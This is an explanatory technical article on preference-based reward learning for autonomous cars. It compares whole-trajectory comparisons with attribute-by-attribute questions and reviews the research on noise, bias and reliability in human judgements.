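# Eliciting preferences one attribute at a time when whole trajectories conflict

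## Learning what a person wants from comparisons

Preference-based reward learning methods find out what a person wants from a machine by having the person choose between examples of its behaviour. In the standard version, someone watches two complete behaviours, such as two drives by an autonomous car through the same junction, and picks the better one. An algorithm uses a series of these choices to estimate what the person values, and the car then drives according to that estimate. Researchers have applied these methods to simulated driving, robot arms, walking exoskeletons and language models.

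A variant of this method elicits preferences one attribute at a time. The person still watches two drives but answers separate questions about their speed, smoothness or distance from other cars, either instead of choosing between the drives overall or in addition to it. The variant is meant for cases where one drive is quicker and the other smoother. An overall choice then requires the person to weigh speed against smoothness, and it shows only which drive they preferred.

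### Drives, attributes and rewards

A trajectory is one complete course of behaviour. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, defines it as a finite sequence of states and actions: for a car, where it is and how fast it is moving at each moment, and what it does next. An attribute is one respect in which trajectories differ; robotics papers usually say "feature". Take two drives through the same traffic, with scores that run from 0 (slowest or roughest) to 1 (fastest or smoothest):

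| | Speed | Smoothness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drive X | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Drive Y | 0.4 | 0.8 |

A reward function is a rule that turns a trajectory into a single number, higher when the trajectory is closer to what the person wants. The usual choice is a weighted sum, also known as a linear reward. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, use it for driving, with seven attributes. With two it reads:

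R(ξ) = w₁ · φ₁(ξ) + w₂ · φ₂(ξ)

Here ξ (the Greek letter xi) stands for any trajectory, φ₁(ξ) is its speed score and φ₂(ξ) is its smoothness score. The weights w₁ and w₂ express how much each attribute matters to this person. A passenger with weights of 0.6 on speed and 0.4 on smoothness gives drive X a reward of 0.54 + 0.12 = 0.66 and drive Y a reward of 0.24 + 0.32 = 0.56, so X wins. With the weights swapped, Y wins by 0.64 to 0.54. With equal weights, both drives have a reward of 0.6.

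A self-driving car chooses its actions by following a rule called a policy, not by using the reward function directly. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) defines a policy as a mapping from each state to a probability distribution over actions. Training software searches for the policy whose trajectories earn the highest reward on average. If the reward function's weights are wrong, a better search only fits the policy more closely to those wrong weights.

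### Why not write the rules down, or show the car how to drive?

Engineers can choose the weights by hand, but the record of doing so is poor. Knox and colleagues examined ten published papers that trained driving software with hand-written rewards. They compared how each reward would score a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway and a car that never leaves its parking space. They could calculate this for nine of the ten rewards, and seven of those nine gave the crash the higher score. None of the nine required safer driving than the team's rough estimate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17, though this comparison is unfair to one of them, which came from work on a racing video game. All eight research groups that explained how they arrived at their rewards had started with a linear reward and adjusted the weights or attributes by trial and error until the behaviour looked right.

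These were research prototypes, not cars on sale, and ten papers is a small set. Still, *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) identifies the same difficulty three years later. A driving reward has to combine competing objectives, such as safety and efficiency, and resolve the conflicts between them. Passengers also weigh these objectives differently, and even a careful engineer cannot know the weights of someone she has never met.

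In inverse reinforcement learning, a person demonstrates a behaviour, such as driving, and an algorithm searches for the reward that best explains it. But *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) points out that many behaviours are hard to demonstrate, such as the motion of an arm with many joints or an aggressive driving manoeuvre. People also find it hard to give a behaviour a numerical score.

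Even a competent demonstration can mislead. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) had 15 students drive in a simulator and brought them back later as passengers. The car then drove in four styles: aggressive, defensive, another participant's, and the student's own, which was disguised by changing the scenery and smoothing the path. On average the students preferred a more defensive style than their own, but they mostly believed they were choosing their own. On each task, 80 to 93 percent gave their top rating to the style they thought closest to their own, while 46 to 67 percent failed to identify which style that was. The sample is small, the simulator did not move, and the gap between own and preferred style was significant on only two of the four tasks. The results are probably enough to justify distrusting demonstrations as a guide to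 comfort, but not to estimate how far off they are in general.

Comparisons avoid both difficulties because the person needs neither skill at the controls nor a scale of points. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) describes choosing as often far easier than giving calibrated scores. The typical question, as worded in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024), is "do you prefer trajectory A or B?" This is a whole comparison, meaning that the person chooses with everything considered.

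*Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (Katz, Maleki and colleagues, 2021) notes that engineers typically code the attributes by hand and use comparisons only to learn how a particular user weighs them. If the engineers leave out an attribute, the user's answers cannot give it any weight. Some preference data also comes from written rules instead of people. *STAGE* (2026), for example, uses such rules to compare pairs of drives and learn continuous values for driving style, because the rules cost less than human judges. Agreement between its style values and the rules is therefore only indirect evidence about what passengers prefer.

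### From choices to weights

People slip, hesitate and change their minds, so a learning algorithm needs a model of how often an answer will go against the person's own reward function. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace it to Ernst Zermelo, who in 1929 wrote of "playing strengths", and to Bradley and Terry's formal treatment of 1952. Applied to drives, it gives the probability that the person picks X over Y:

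P(X over Y) = exp(β·R(X)) / [exp(β·R(X)) + exp(β·R(Y))] = 1 / (1 + exp(−β·[R(X) − R(Y)]))

R(X) and R(Y) are the rewards of the two drives, and exp is the exponential function, which keeps every term positive. The consistency parameter β (beta), often called a rationality coefficient in robotics papers, sets how reliably the person's answers follow the reward. At β = 0 the answers are random. When one drive's reward is a full point higher, the person picks it about 73 percent of the time at β = 1 and more than 99 percent of the time at β = 5. If the passenger weighs speed and smoothness equally, drives X and Y have equal rewards, so the predicted chance of picking either one is 50 percent at any β.

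The formula depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding the same constant to both doesn't change the predictions. β and the weights appear only as a product, so doubling every weight and halving β also leaves the predictions unchanged. The scale therefore has to be set by a convention, such as requiring the weights to sum to one.

The algorithm then uses this formula to infer the weights from the person's answers. It starts with a probability for each possible set of weights. After each answer, it multiplies each probability by the chance that a person with those weights would have given that answer, then rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose for simplicity that the passenger never errs, and picks X. Since R(X) − R(Y) = 0.5·w₁ − 0.5·w₂, speed must have the larger weight, which rules out half the candidates. Those left still include weights on speed of 0.51 and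 0.99, and passengers with those weights would want very different cars. Another comparison can narrow the range. If one drive is 0.2 faster than the other and 0.6 less smooth, only a passenger with a weight above 0.75 on speed will choose it.

So each answer moves one boundary, and Bıyık considers how little information this provides an important limitation of comparative feedback. Sadigh and colleagues address this by having the algorithm choose each question, picking the one expected to eliminate the most candidate weights.

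### Conflict within a person and disagreement between people

Drives X and Y are a conflicting pair because each is better in at least one attribute that matters to the person. Whether a pair conflicts therefore depends on the person. For a passenger who doesn't care about smoothness, X is simply better. X also doesn't conflict with a drive that has speed 0.3 and smoothness 0.2, because that drive is worse on both. Anyone who likes speed and smoothness would easily and reliably choose X over it, whatever weights they give the two, so their choice reveals almost nothing about those weights. Conflicting pairs reveal how a person balances two attributes. *Drive As You Like* (2025) describes trade-offs between comfort and efficiency as a common part of real driving, so such pairs are not rare.

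Disagreement between people is different from conflict within one person, but the two can produce the same data. A passenger who weights speed and smoothness equally might waver between X and Y and pick each half the time. Two other passengers, one with a weight of 0.9 on speed and the other with 0.9 on smoothness, might answer promptly and always differ, so their pooled answers would also split evenly. An algorithm that fits a single linear reward to those pooled answers will settle on equal weights, which describe neither of the two.

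Collecting more pairwise comparisons may not help when judges differ. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that, in this case, pairwise choices alone cannot identify the underlying mix of preferences, and that recovering it takes rankings of three or more options. For a car with a few regular users, keeping each passenger's answers separate does not fully solve the problem, because one person's aims can also shift. In the simulator study by Basu and colleagues, the gap between people's own driving style and the style they preferred varied with the driving task, and Bıyık uses a mixture of several reward functions both for groups and for a single person with varying objectives.

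One person's conflicting preferences can also form a cycle, which the Bradley–Terry model cannot represent. For example, a passenger might take the faster drive when the difference in speed is striking (say, above 0.3) and otherwise the smoother one. If we add a drive M halfway between X and Y, with speed 0.65 and smoothness 0.55, she picks M over X, Y over M, and X over Y. No reward function can reproduce this cycle, since each drive would need a higher reward than itself. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* says such cycles arise when different attributes dominate different comparisons, as they do here. An algorithm will still fit a reward to her answers. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the standard fit yields the reward whose predicted probabilities are closest to the real ones, averaged over the pairs in the data, so the result depends partly on which pairs she is shown.

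### Four questions that sound alike

Asking about attributes instead of whole drives can mean several things. The answers below come from the passenger who weights speed at 0.6 and smoothness at 0.4, and who has just chosen X.

| Question | What the answer is | Her answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which drive is smoother? | A description of the drives | Y |
| Whose smoothness do you prefer, other things being equal? | An evaluation of one attribute | Y, if she always likes more smoothness |
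| Which attribute was most responsible for your choice? | A reason for a choice | Speed |
| How much smoothness would you give up for more speed? | A trade-off rate | Up to 0.15 for a gain of 0.1 |

An attribute comparison is the question of which of two trajectories is better in one named attribute. For smoothness, "better" can mean the drive that is smoother, which an accelerometer could settle, or the drive whose smoothness the passenger prefers. These can differ because some people find very gentle braking sluggish and would rather have the firmer drive. The linear reward doesn't allow for this difference, since a positive weight on smoothness makes more always better. For a passenger who likes a moderate amount, the engineer would have to redefine the attribute, perhaps as closeness to her preferred level. Either way, her answer is a partial preference that holds other things equal,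 so it cannot by itself rank X against Y.

The deciding-attribute question is about one particular choice. Basu, Singhal and Dragan ask which feature is "most responsible for the difference in your preference", and they model the answer as depending on each attribute's weight multiplied by the gap between the two trajectories on that attribute. X and Y differ by 0.5 on both attributes, so here the answer identifies the attribute with the larger weight. When the gaps are unequal, the answer can be the attribute with the smaller weight. For example, someone with a weight of 0.3 on speed and 0.7 on smoothness should name speed if two drives differ by 0.8 in speed and 0.1 in smoothness.

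A trade-off rate comes closest to the weights themselves. In the linear reward it equals their ratio, 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5, which gives the 0.15 in the table. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) comes close to this with queries that ask a person to set the weights of a few features while the others stay fixed. These queries are demanding because the person must again express a preference as a number.

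Judging the parts of an option separately and then combining the judgements is much older than this work. The approach comes from decision analysis, the discipline of choosing systematically among options with competing merits. Knox and colleagues use that field's vocabulary when they call driving a "multiattribute problem". In machine learning, Basu, Singhal and Dragan credit earlier work with using questions about features to train classifiers in 2006 and to teach robots by demonstration in 2011. In 2018 they extended such questions to learning rewards from comparisons.

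## Why judgements of whole trajectories become unreliable when attributes conflict

Comparisons of whole trajectories can mislead a learning algorithm through noise, bias or lost information. Noise is random variation in how the same passenger answers the same question at different times. Repeating the question averages it out. Bias is a systematic shift, as when a passenger gives speed more weight while choosing than she does on reflection. Further answers then only make the algorithm more certain of the wrong weights. Information is lost when an answer is correct but omits something the algorithm needs. Conflict between attributes can cause all three in several ways.

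### Gains and losses cancel

Suppose a passenger weights speed at 0.55 and smoothness at 0.45. Drive X scores 0.5 higher than drive Y on speed, which adds 0.275 to its reward, and 0.5 lower on smoothness, which subtracts 0.225, so its total reward is only 0.05 higher. Under the Bradley–Terry model with β at 5, she has a 56 percent chance of choosing X. If the car asks her only which drive is smoother, nothing offsets the gap of 0.5, and with the same β she answers correctly 92 percent of the time.

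The table repeats the calculation for X and a drive Z that is both slow and rough, with speed 0.3 and smoothness 0.2.

| Chance of an answer that fits her reward function | Whole comparison | Speed only | Smoothness only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X and Y (conflicting) | 56% | 92% | 92% |
| X and Z (X better on both) | 87% | 95% | 62% |

She compares X and Z as whole drives quite reliably, so her trouble with X and Y comes from the conflict between attributes, not from judging a whole drive. Comparing a single attribute can even be less reliable than comparing whole drives when the gap is small, as it is for X and Z, which differ by only 0.1 in smoothness.

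Using the same β for both questions assumes that people judge smoothness as consistently as they judge whole drives, which only measurements can settle. In *Random error in holistic evaluations and additive decompositions of multiattribute utility*, Ravinder found less random error in evaluations assembled from separate attributes than in overall ones. The 92 percent also assumes that her answer depends on the full gap of 0.5. If it depends on the gap multiplied by her weight of 0.45, the figure falls to 75 percent. Still, β for the smoothness question would have to drop from 5 to 0.5 before that answer became as unreliable as the whole comparison of X and Y.

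This first cause is pure noise. If she answered independently each time, a majority vote over about 170 repetitions would identify the drive she prefers with 95 percent reliability, while three repetitions would be enough for the smoothness question. That is too many repetitions to ask of a passenger, but her mistakes also do little harm, since choosing Y lowers her reward by only 0.05. The near-even split also suggests that the two attributes matter about equally to her. The 56 and 92 percent figures measure success at different tasks, since an answer about smoothness alone can't rank the two drives.

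### People are unsure of their own weights

So far the passenger has had fixed weights and has only occasionally made mistakes in her answers, but her weights may not be settled. Suppose her weight on speed varies between occasions, following a normal distribution with a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and the rest of the weight is on smoothness. The difference in reward between X and Y is w₁ − 0.5, so her preference flips whenever her weight on speed falls below 0.5, about 31 percent of the time. Even if she always answered without mistakes, her answers on two separate occasions would contradict each other about 43 percent of the time.

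For X and Z the difference is 0.1 + 0.5·w₁, which is at least 0.1 for every possible weight, so her uncertainty about the weights affects only how strongly she prefers X. Her answer to the smoothness question doesn't depend on the weights, so her uncertainty can't change it.

This is noise too, but it is harder to average out. If her weights shift with her mood or the purpose of the trip, the same shift affects every answer she gives in one sitting. Asking her fifty questions on a Monday morning may then give a precise estimate of what she wants on Monday mornings, but not of what she wants in general.

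Fischer, Luce and Jia (2000), in *Attribute conflict and preference uncertainty*, looked for this sort of uncertainty by measuring response time and error as participants evaluated options with several attributes. Judgements were slower and less accurate when some of an option's attributes were good and others poor, and faster and more accurate when attribute values were very high or very low. The options that took longest to judge also tended to produce the most error, as one would expect if a single underlying uncertainty caused both. Differences between participants, by contrast, showed the familiar trade-off between effort and accuracy.

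Luce, Jia and Fischer (2003), in *How Much Do You Like it?*, replicated the effect of conflict on judgements. They describe the earlier work as a study of test–retest reliability, or how well a person's repeated judgements agree. In the new study, they also measured uncertainty directly by having participants place confidence intervals around their evaluations of consumer purchases.

These experiments tested conflict within a single option, whereas X and Y conflict with each other. Drive X is conflicted on its own because it scores 0.9 for speed and 0.3 for smoothness, while a drive that scores 0.6 on both is not. The findings therefore support the claim about pairs only indirectly, and whether they apply to pairs depends on what causes the effect.

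In a companion paper with the same main title, *Attribute Conflict and Preference Uncertainty*, Fischer, Jia and Luce (2000) offer a possible cause in a family of models called RandMAU (random multiattribute utility). In these models, the weights and the curvature of each attribute's value scale vary randomly. Curvature describes whether, for instance, the first gains in speed matter more to a person than later ones. Some of the models add the weighted attributes, as the linear reward does, while others combine them by multiplication.

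A simple additive case with random weights shows why conflict matters. With two weights that sum to one, a drive's reward is

R(ξ) = φ₂(ξ) + w₁ · [φ₁(ξ) − φ₂(ξ)]

If w₁ has a standard deviation of 0.1, the reward has a standard deviation of 0.1 times the gap between the drive's two scores. That is 0.06 for drive X and zero for a drive that scores 0.6 on both attributes, since her weights make no difference when the scores are equal. The difference in reward between X and Y averages 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.1, so it often changes sign. The difference between X and Z averages 0.375 with a standard deviation of 0.05.

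Uncertain curvature can also flip a preference. If the passenger's value for speed follows the square root of the speed score, X's speed advantage shrinks from 0.5 to about 0.32, and with weights of 0.55 and 0.45 she now prefers Y. Her separate judgements of speed and smoothness stay the same, because curving a scale doesn't change the order of the scores on it.

In simulations, the multiplicative version reproduced the effects of both conflict and extreme values that Fischer, Luce and Jia had observed. This makes random weights and curvature a plausible explanation, but the match doesn't rule out other causes.

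Some inconsistency probably has little to do with conflict. *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability* reports that one in five respondents changed their answer when asked to choose between the same two political candidates again, even when the candidates differed on every attribute, including party, age and personal qualities. The study concludes that this instability must have some cause other than similarity between the options, and that this cause is independent of how strongly people prefer one of them. Attributes can still conflict when candidates differ on all of them, for example when one has the right party and the other the better character, so conflict may explain some of the changed answers. But if some of them come from wandering attention, answers to a question about a single attribute, such as smoothness, would be inconsistent for the same reason.

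### People simplify hard choices

Weighing a gain in one attribute against a loss in another takes effort, and people may fall back on a simpler rule. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, reported that under certain conditions people's choices run in consistent and predictable cycles. One rule that can produce such cycles is a lexicographic semiorder, in which a person compares the options on the most important attribute and turns to the next one only if the first difference is too small to matter. The passenger whose choices among X, Y and the halfway drive M ran in a cycle was following such a rule. This is bias, because asking the questions again produces the same cycle.

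Researchers dispute how often people choose this way. In *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007) explain that Tversky's evidence, which included choices between specially constructed gambles, stayed controversial because his statistical analysis didn't allow participants to have different true preference orders. In *Transitivity of preferences* (2011), Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober reconsidered Tversky's data along with data from more than 20 other studies of people and animals, and concluded that unambiguous evidence of cyclical preferences was lacking.

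Part of the difficulty is that varying weights can imitate a cycle. Take a passenger who cares only about speed on some days, only about smoothness on others, and only about distance from other cars on the rest, with each equally likely. She compares three drives:

| | Speed | Smoothness | Distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drive A | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Drive B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Drive C | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

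Suppose a person has a consistent ranking of trajectories A, B and C on any given day, but her ranking changes between days. Over many days, she picks A over C, C over B and B over A, each two thirds of the time. Those three figures add up to 200 percent, the most that any mixture of consistent rankings can produce. Cyclic majorities of 60 percent add up to only 180 percent, so a learning algorithm can't determine from them whether she is using a shortcut or changing her mind.

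Birnbaum (2010) tested lexicographic semiorders directly and found that few people's choices between gambles fit any of them. Gambles are very different from car rides, but the result makes it risky to assume that passengers commonly follow this rule.

Tversky later proposed another shortcut, called elimination by aspects. The person picks one desirable aspect, with a probability that depends on its importance, and discards every option that lacks it. She repeats this until one option remains. Suppose the passenger's aspects are "speed above 0.5" and "smoothness above 0.5", with importances of 0.55 and 0.45. Drive X has only the first and drive Y only the second, so she picks X 55 percent of the time, almost the same as the 56 percent from the weighted sum. If the engineers raise X's smoothness from 0.3 to 0.49, her chance of picking X rises to 66 percent under the weighted sum at β = 5,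 but stays at 55 percent under elimination by aspects because X still falls short of 0.5. This shortcut therefore loses information about the improvement, and an algorithm that assumes a weighted sum will misinterpret the information that remains in her answers.

A shortcut can also distort the weights without producing cycles. In the prominence effect, a person's most important attribute counts for more when she chooses between options than when she matches them, which means adjusting one option until the two seem equally good. Suppose the passenger sees drive X and a version of drive Y with its smoothness left blank, and she fills in 0.91 to make the two equally good. Her answer fits weights of 0.55 on speed and 0.45 on smoothness. If she then had to choose between the drives, the prominence effect would lead her to favour X because it is better on speed, the attribute that matters more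 to her. Suppose she picks X 70 percent of the time. An algorithm that assumes β = 5 would infer a weight of about 0.70 on speed instead of 0.55.

Calling this a bias in her choices assumes that matching reveals her real weights, which isn't obvious. Her choices may be closer to what she wants from the car, and matching may make her treat the attributes too evenly. Either way, the two methods give different weights, and more questions of the same type won't reconcile them. Asking only which drive is smoother avoids the problem, but only because it leaves out the trade-off.

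### One answer does not show which attribute produced it

Even if the passenger has fixed weights, takes no shortcuts and makes no mistakes, we can't tell from her choice of X over Y whether she chose X for its speed, its distance from other cars or something else.

Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) analyse this loss, which they call "criterion dilution", in *Rubric Curriculum RL*. They train language models to write stories and answer health questions, and the judge is a frozen copy of the model being trained. The judge compares two outputs on one criterion at a time, such as plot coherence or originality. The authors describe their analysis of why this helps as informal, but the mathematics is short and also applies to drives.

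Let Δₘ be the gap between two options on criterion m. A judge who considers only that criterion prefers the first option with probability

p_crit = σ(β · Δₘ)

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), as in the Bradley–Terry model. A judge who considers everything prefers it with probability

p_whole = σ(β · [αₘ · Δₘ + Zₘ])

Here αₘ is the weight of criterion m in the overall verdict, and Zₘ is the combined effect of all the other criteria. Zₘ can strengthen, cancel or reverse the effect of Δₘ.

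The next step is to calculate how much a single answer reveals about Δₘ. The usual measure is Fisher information, which is higher when a small change in Δₘ would noticeably change the chance of each answer. In the whole comparison, αₘ shrinks the effect of any such change, and because the measure squares the effect, the weight is squared as well:

information from whole / information from criterion = αₘ² · [p_whole · (1 − p_whole)] / [p_crit · (1 − p_crit)]

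When both answers are near 50–50, the terms in square brackets cancel and the ratio is αₘ². The researchers used 13 criteria for stories. If all of them counted equally, a verdict on the whole story would contain 1/169 as much information about originality as a verdict on originality alone.

The ratio is much closer to one for drives X and Y. The squared weight of smoothness is 0.45² ≈ 0.20, but the smoothness answer is already 92 percent predictable, so it reveals little about the exact size of the gap. Putting 56 and 92 percent into the formula gives a ratio of about 0.71. With a larger gap in smoothness and an evenly balanced overall choice, the ratio can exceed one. However, the formula overstates how informative the whole comparison is. As Motwani and colleagues point out, it treats Zₘ as fixed, while a learner who sees only the overall verdict can't separate Zₘ from the effect of criterion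 m.

A more serious limit for cars is that the theorem concerns information about the gap, not the weight. No instrument measures the originality of a story, so it makes sense to ask a judge. A car's software can often calculate from the trajectory how two drives differ in speed or smoothness, but it lacks the passenger's weights. The formula for p_crit doesn't contain the weight αₘ, so an attribute comparison provides no information about it. Criterion dilution is therefore a strong argument for attribute questions when the attribute is hard to measure, such as how safe a drive feels, but a weak one when the unknown is how much the attribute matters.

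The experimental results don't isolate the effect of separate judgements either. On a fiction-writing benchmark judged by another language model, stories from the new method beat those of the original model 73.9 percent of the time, compared with 57.5 percent for a method that scores each story on the full list of criteria. But the new method also replaces scores with comparisons and introduces the criteria gradually during training, so the gain can't be attributed entirely to separate judgements.

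The missing reasons also make it harder to interpret answers pooled from many people, where a single reward may not describe any of them. *PrefMoE* (2026) proposes learning rewards from large collections of preference labels by modelling several patterns of preference, which it infers from the labels. This avoids extra questions, but the inferred reasons may be wrong, and people could have been asked for them directly.

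### Some differences are easy to miss

The passenger may also fail to notice a difference that matters to her. Perhaps one drive followed a lorry much too closely while she was concentrating on how fast and how smooth the two drives were. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, gives a model of comparisons by people with limited attention. For each pair, the log-odds of the answer, meaning the logarithm of the ratio between the chances of the two possible choices, are

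log-odds = η + β · Δ

In this model, Δ is the difference in reward that the person would find after considering everything relevant, β is an attention multiplier that varies from pair to pair, and η covers influences unrelated to the reward, such as the order in which the options appear. A split near 50–50 can therefore mean either that the options are close in reward or that the difference between them is hard to notice. The standard Bradley–Terry model, with one β for all pairs, treats both cases as a small difference in reward.

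Each answer carries less information when differences are hidden. Xing proves that when β is small, this information shrinks with the square of β. For the difference of 0.05 between X and Y, the resulting bound implies that any method needs at least 53 answers at β = 5, and at least 208 at β = 2.5, to identify the better drive with at most 5 percent error.

Uneven attention can also create bias. In Xing's example, options A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. A small majority, say 60 percent, prefers A to B, and the same share prefers A to C, while 88 percent prefer B to C because that difference is much easier to see. Every majority is correct, but no single set of rewards matches all three percentages. When all pairs are sampled equally, the standard fit ranks B above A because B beats C by such a wide margin. More answers of the same kind don't correct this. Xing also shows that,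 without further assumptions, choices alone can't separate reward, attention and other influences, because many reward functions explain the same data equally well.

Xing looked for signs of this in votes from Chatbot Arena, a platform where people compare the answers of two language models. Removing ties and rarely compared pairs left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models. About 4.2 percent of the variation in the log-odds was cyclical, meaning that no single score per model could represent it, while sampling noise alone would produce about 2.5 percent on average. The excess is statistically significant (p = 0.008) but small, and it weakens when ties count as half a win for each side. It also doesn't prove that attention is the cause, because the votes combine many people and many questions, and conflicting preferences among voters could produce the same pattern.

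A second dataset measures the model's components more directly. In an earlier experiment, 25 participants judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle, in 31,854 trials with known correct answers. The participants' consistency, the equivalent of β, ranged from 0.45 to 2.70. This sixfold difference on a task with a single attribute is a reason to doubt that one value of β will suit all passengers or all questions. Average response times fell from 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close to the target to 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest, while almost nothing about the size of the difference could be learned from the choices themselves. Response times would be harder to interpret for drives, because Fischer, Luce and Jia found that conflicting attributes also slow people down. A long pause could mean that two drives are nearly equal, or that one of them is hard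 to evaluate.

Xing argues that better question selection can't make up for a lack of attention, and that a way of asking helps to the extent that it increases attention to the comparisons that matter. Attribute questions might do this. If asked "Which car kept the better distance from the lorry?", the passenger knows where to look, whereas if she compares whole trajectories, she has to find the difference herself and then weigh it against speed and smoothness. This benefit is inferred from the model, since neither dataset included such questions. It also depends on someone having thought to ask about the lorry.

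## How reliable judgements of single attributes are

The case for attribute questions assumes that people answer them well. If a passenger wavers as much over which of two drives is smoother as over which she prefers, splitting the question loses much of its appeal. Psychologists and decision analysts have compared judgements of parts and wholes since the 1970s, mostly with jobs, colleges and apartments, and have found judgements of parts to be better less often than theory suggests.

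### Steady answers and right answers

Reliability is agreement between repeated judgements, either by one person on two occasions (test–retest reliability) or by several judges of the same drive (inter-rater reliability). Validity means that the judgements reflect what the person actually wants.

A method can produce reliable answers that are wrong, or unreliable answers whose majority is right. Suppose a passenger always assumes the quieter car is the smoother one. She repeats this mistake every time, and passengers who share it agree with her, so her answers are reliable both across repetitions and between people, but still wrong. Another passenger doesn't have this bias but is easily distracted, and she answers correctly 60 percent of the time. Two of her answers to the same question match only 52 percent of the time, barely more often than two coin tosses would, but the majority answer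 over enough repetitions would be right.

Most experiments measure reliability. Cho (1992) explains in *Effects of Decomposition Level on the Intrarater Reliability of Multiattribute Alternative Evaluation* that researchers use consistency as a second-best measure of quality because there are few external standards to check preferences against.

### How separate errors cancel

Suppose a passenger rates a drive on N attributes, and each rating is her settled opinion plus a random error with standard deviation s. If the errors are independent and the attributes count equally, the average of her ratings has the variance

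Var(average) = (s² + s² + … + s²) / N² = s² / N

If the ratings of N attributes have independent errors, each with standard deviation s, the error of their average has standard deviation s/√N, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. This is 0.71·s for two attributes and 0.50·s for four. Cho compares these figures with a single overall rating that also has an error of s, because both use the same scale.

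This derivation doesn't require the parts to be easier to judge than the whole. Averaging four overall ratings with independent errors would give the same improvement. But a passenger who rates drive X four times in a row will remember her first answer and repeat it, error included, whereas questions about four attributes make her think again each time. So when an experiment finds that recombined scores are steadier than overall ones, averaging alone might explain the result, and it doesn't show that people judge any single attribute better than the whole.

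Unequal weights reduce the benefit. The error becomes s·√(w₁² + w₂² + …), which is 0.71·s for weights of 0.55 and 0.45 but 0.91·s for weights of 0.9 and 0.1, since one rating then does nearly all the work. If the passenger also has to judge the weights, their errors enter too:

Var(total) = Σ wᵢ² · Var(ratingᵢ) + Σ ratingᵢ² · Var(wᵢ)

*Random Error in Additive Decompositions of Multi-attribute Utility* (Ravinder and Kleinmuntz, 1991) describes how inconsistency in the parts propagates to the total, and sets out conditions under which decomposition still improves consistency. In Cho's worst case, where there are two attributes and nearly everything depends on one of them, the combined score has 22 percent more error than an overall rating.

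Errors that the ratings share don't cancel. Let each rating's error be u + vᵢ, where u is common to all the ratings of a drive and vᵢ belongs to one attribute. Averaging shrinks the v's and leaves u untouched. If ρ (rho) is the share of the error variance that comes from u, then

Var(average) = s² · [ρ + (1 − ρ) / N]

With ρ at 0.3, four attributes reduce the error to 0.69·s instead of 0.50·s, and adding more attributes can't bring it below 0.55·s. When two drives are compared, the effect of u depends on its source. A cheerful mood that raises every rating of both drives by the same amount cancels out when the algorithm subtracts one drive's score from the other's, but a liking for drive X alone raises every rating of X and stays in the difference.

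Under the formulas, a larger N always looks better, so an engineer may also be tempted to keep splitting attributes. But splitting an attribute can increase the weight people give it, as two studies by Weber and colleagues, reviewed by Cho, found. In one, people evaluated cars using either a single attribute for cost per mile or two attributes, depreciation and operating costs, and they gave the two together significantly more weight than the single one. In the other, people also gave extra weight to the parts that the researchers had specified in detail. Splitting "smoothness" into braking, cornering and acceleration could therefore make a passenger's scores steadier but overstate how much smoothness matters to her.

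### Steadier scores without a steadier order

In Ravinder's 1992 experiment, two groups evaluated options twice. The options had three attributes for one group and five for the other. Everyone evaluated the options overall and also judged the attributes and their weights separately. In both groups, evaluations assembled from the separate judgements had significantly less random error than the overall evaluations.

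The number of attributes made no significant difference, though. With equal weights and independent errors, five attributes should leave over a fifth less error than three. If 30 percent of the error variance is shared across attributes, the reduction is only about 9 percent, which an experiment could easily miss. Shared errors, unequal weights or too small a sample could each explain the result.

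In Cho's own experiment, participants evaluated six hypothetical jobs in two identical sessions two weeks apart, at four levels of detail, from a single overall score to twelve specific attributes. The more attributes they used, the less their scores changed between sessions, with diminishing returns. But the correlation between the two sessions' scores did not improve significantly, and Cho concludes that breaking a judgement into attributes may not make how people rank the options more consistent.

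One possible reason is that averaging shrinks real differences along with errors. The correlation between two sessions is roughly

r = V / (V + E)

where V is the variance between the options' settled scores and E is the variance of the errors. If V is 100 and E is 25, r is 0.8. Halving both standard deviations gives 25 / (25 + 6.25), which is again 0.8. Someone who judges jobs mainly by pay will spread them far apart, while someone who averages twelve attributes will bunch them together, because a job that pays well often does badly on something else. Drives X and Y behave the same way, since their plain averages are both 0.6.

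The same split between scores and order appears in work on the principle of "divide and conquer", which holds that people should break a hard decision into parts and then combine the parts logically. Morera and Budescu (1998) tested two procedures in *A Psychometric Analysis of the Divide-and-Conquer Principle in Multicriteria Decision-Making*. In SMARTS, people rate each option on each attribute and then weight the attributes. In the Analytic Hierarchy Process (AHP), they compare options two at a time on each attribute, so AHP is the closer of the two to an attribute comparison. The AHP results went against the principle on a measure of whether the rank order stayed the same over time. The SMARTS results showed trends against the predicted effect of making the decision more complex, on a measure based on the scores.

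Three years later, in *Random error reduction in analytic hierarchies*, Morera and Budescu (2001) measured the random error in AHP judgements and found the decomposed ones more consistent than the overall ones. The two findings are compatible if decomposition improves the consistency of the numbers more than that of the ranking. That would be a mixed result for a car that has to choose between drives, because the car will act on the ranking.

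### Agreement between judges

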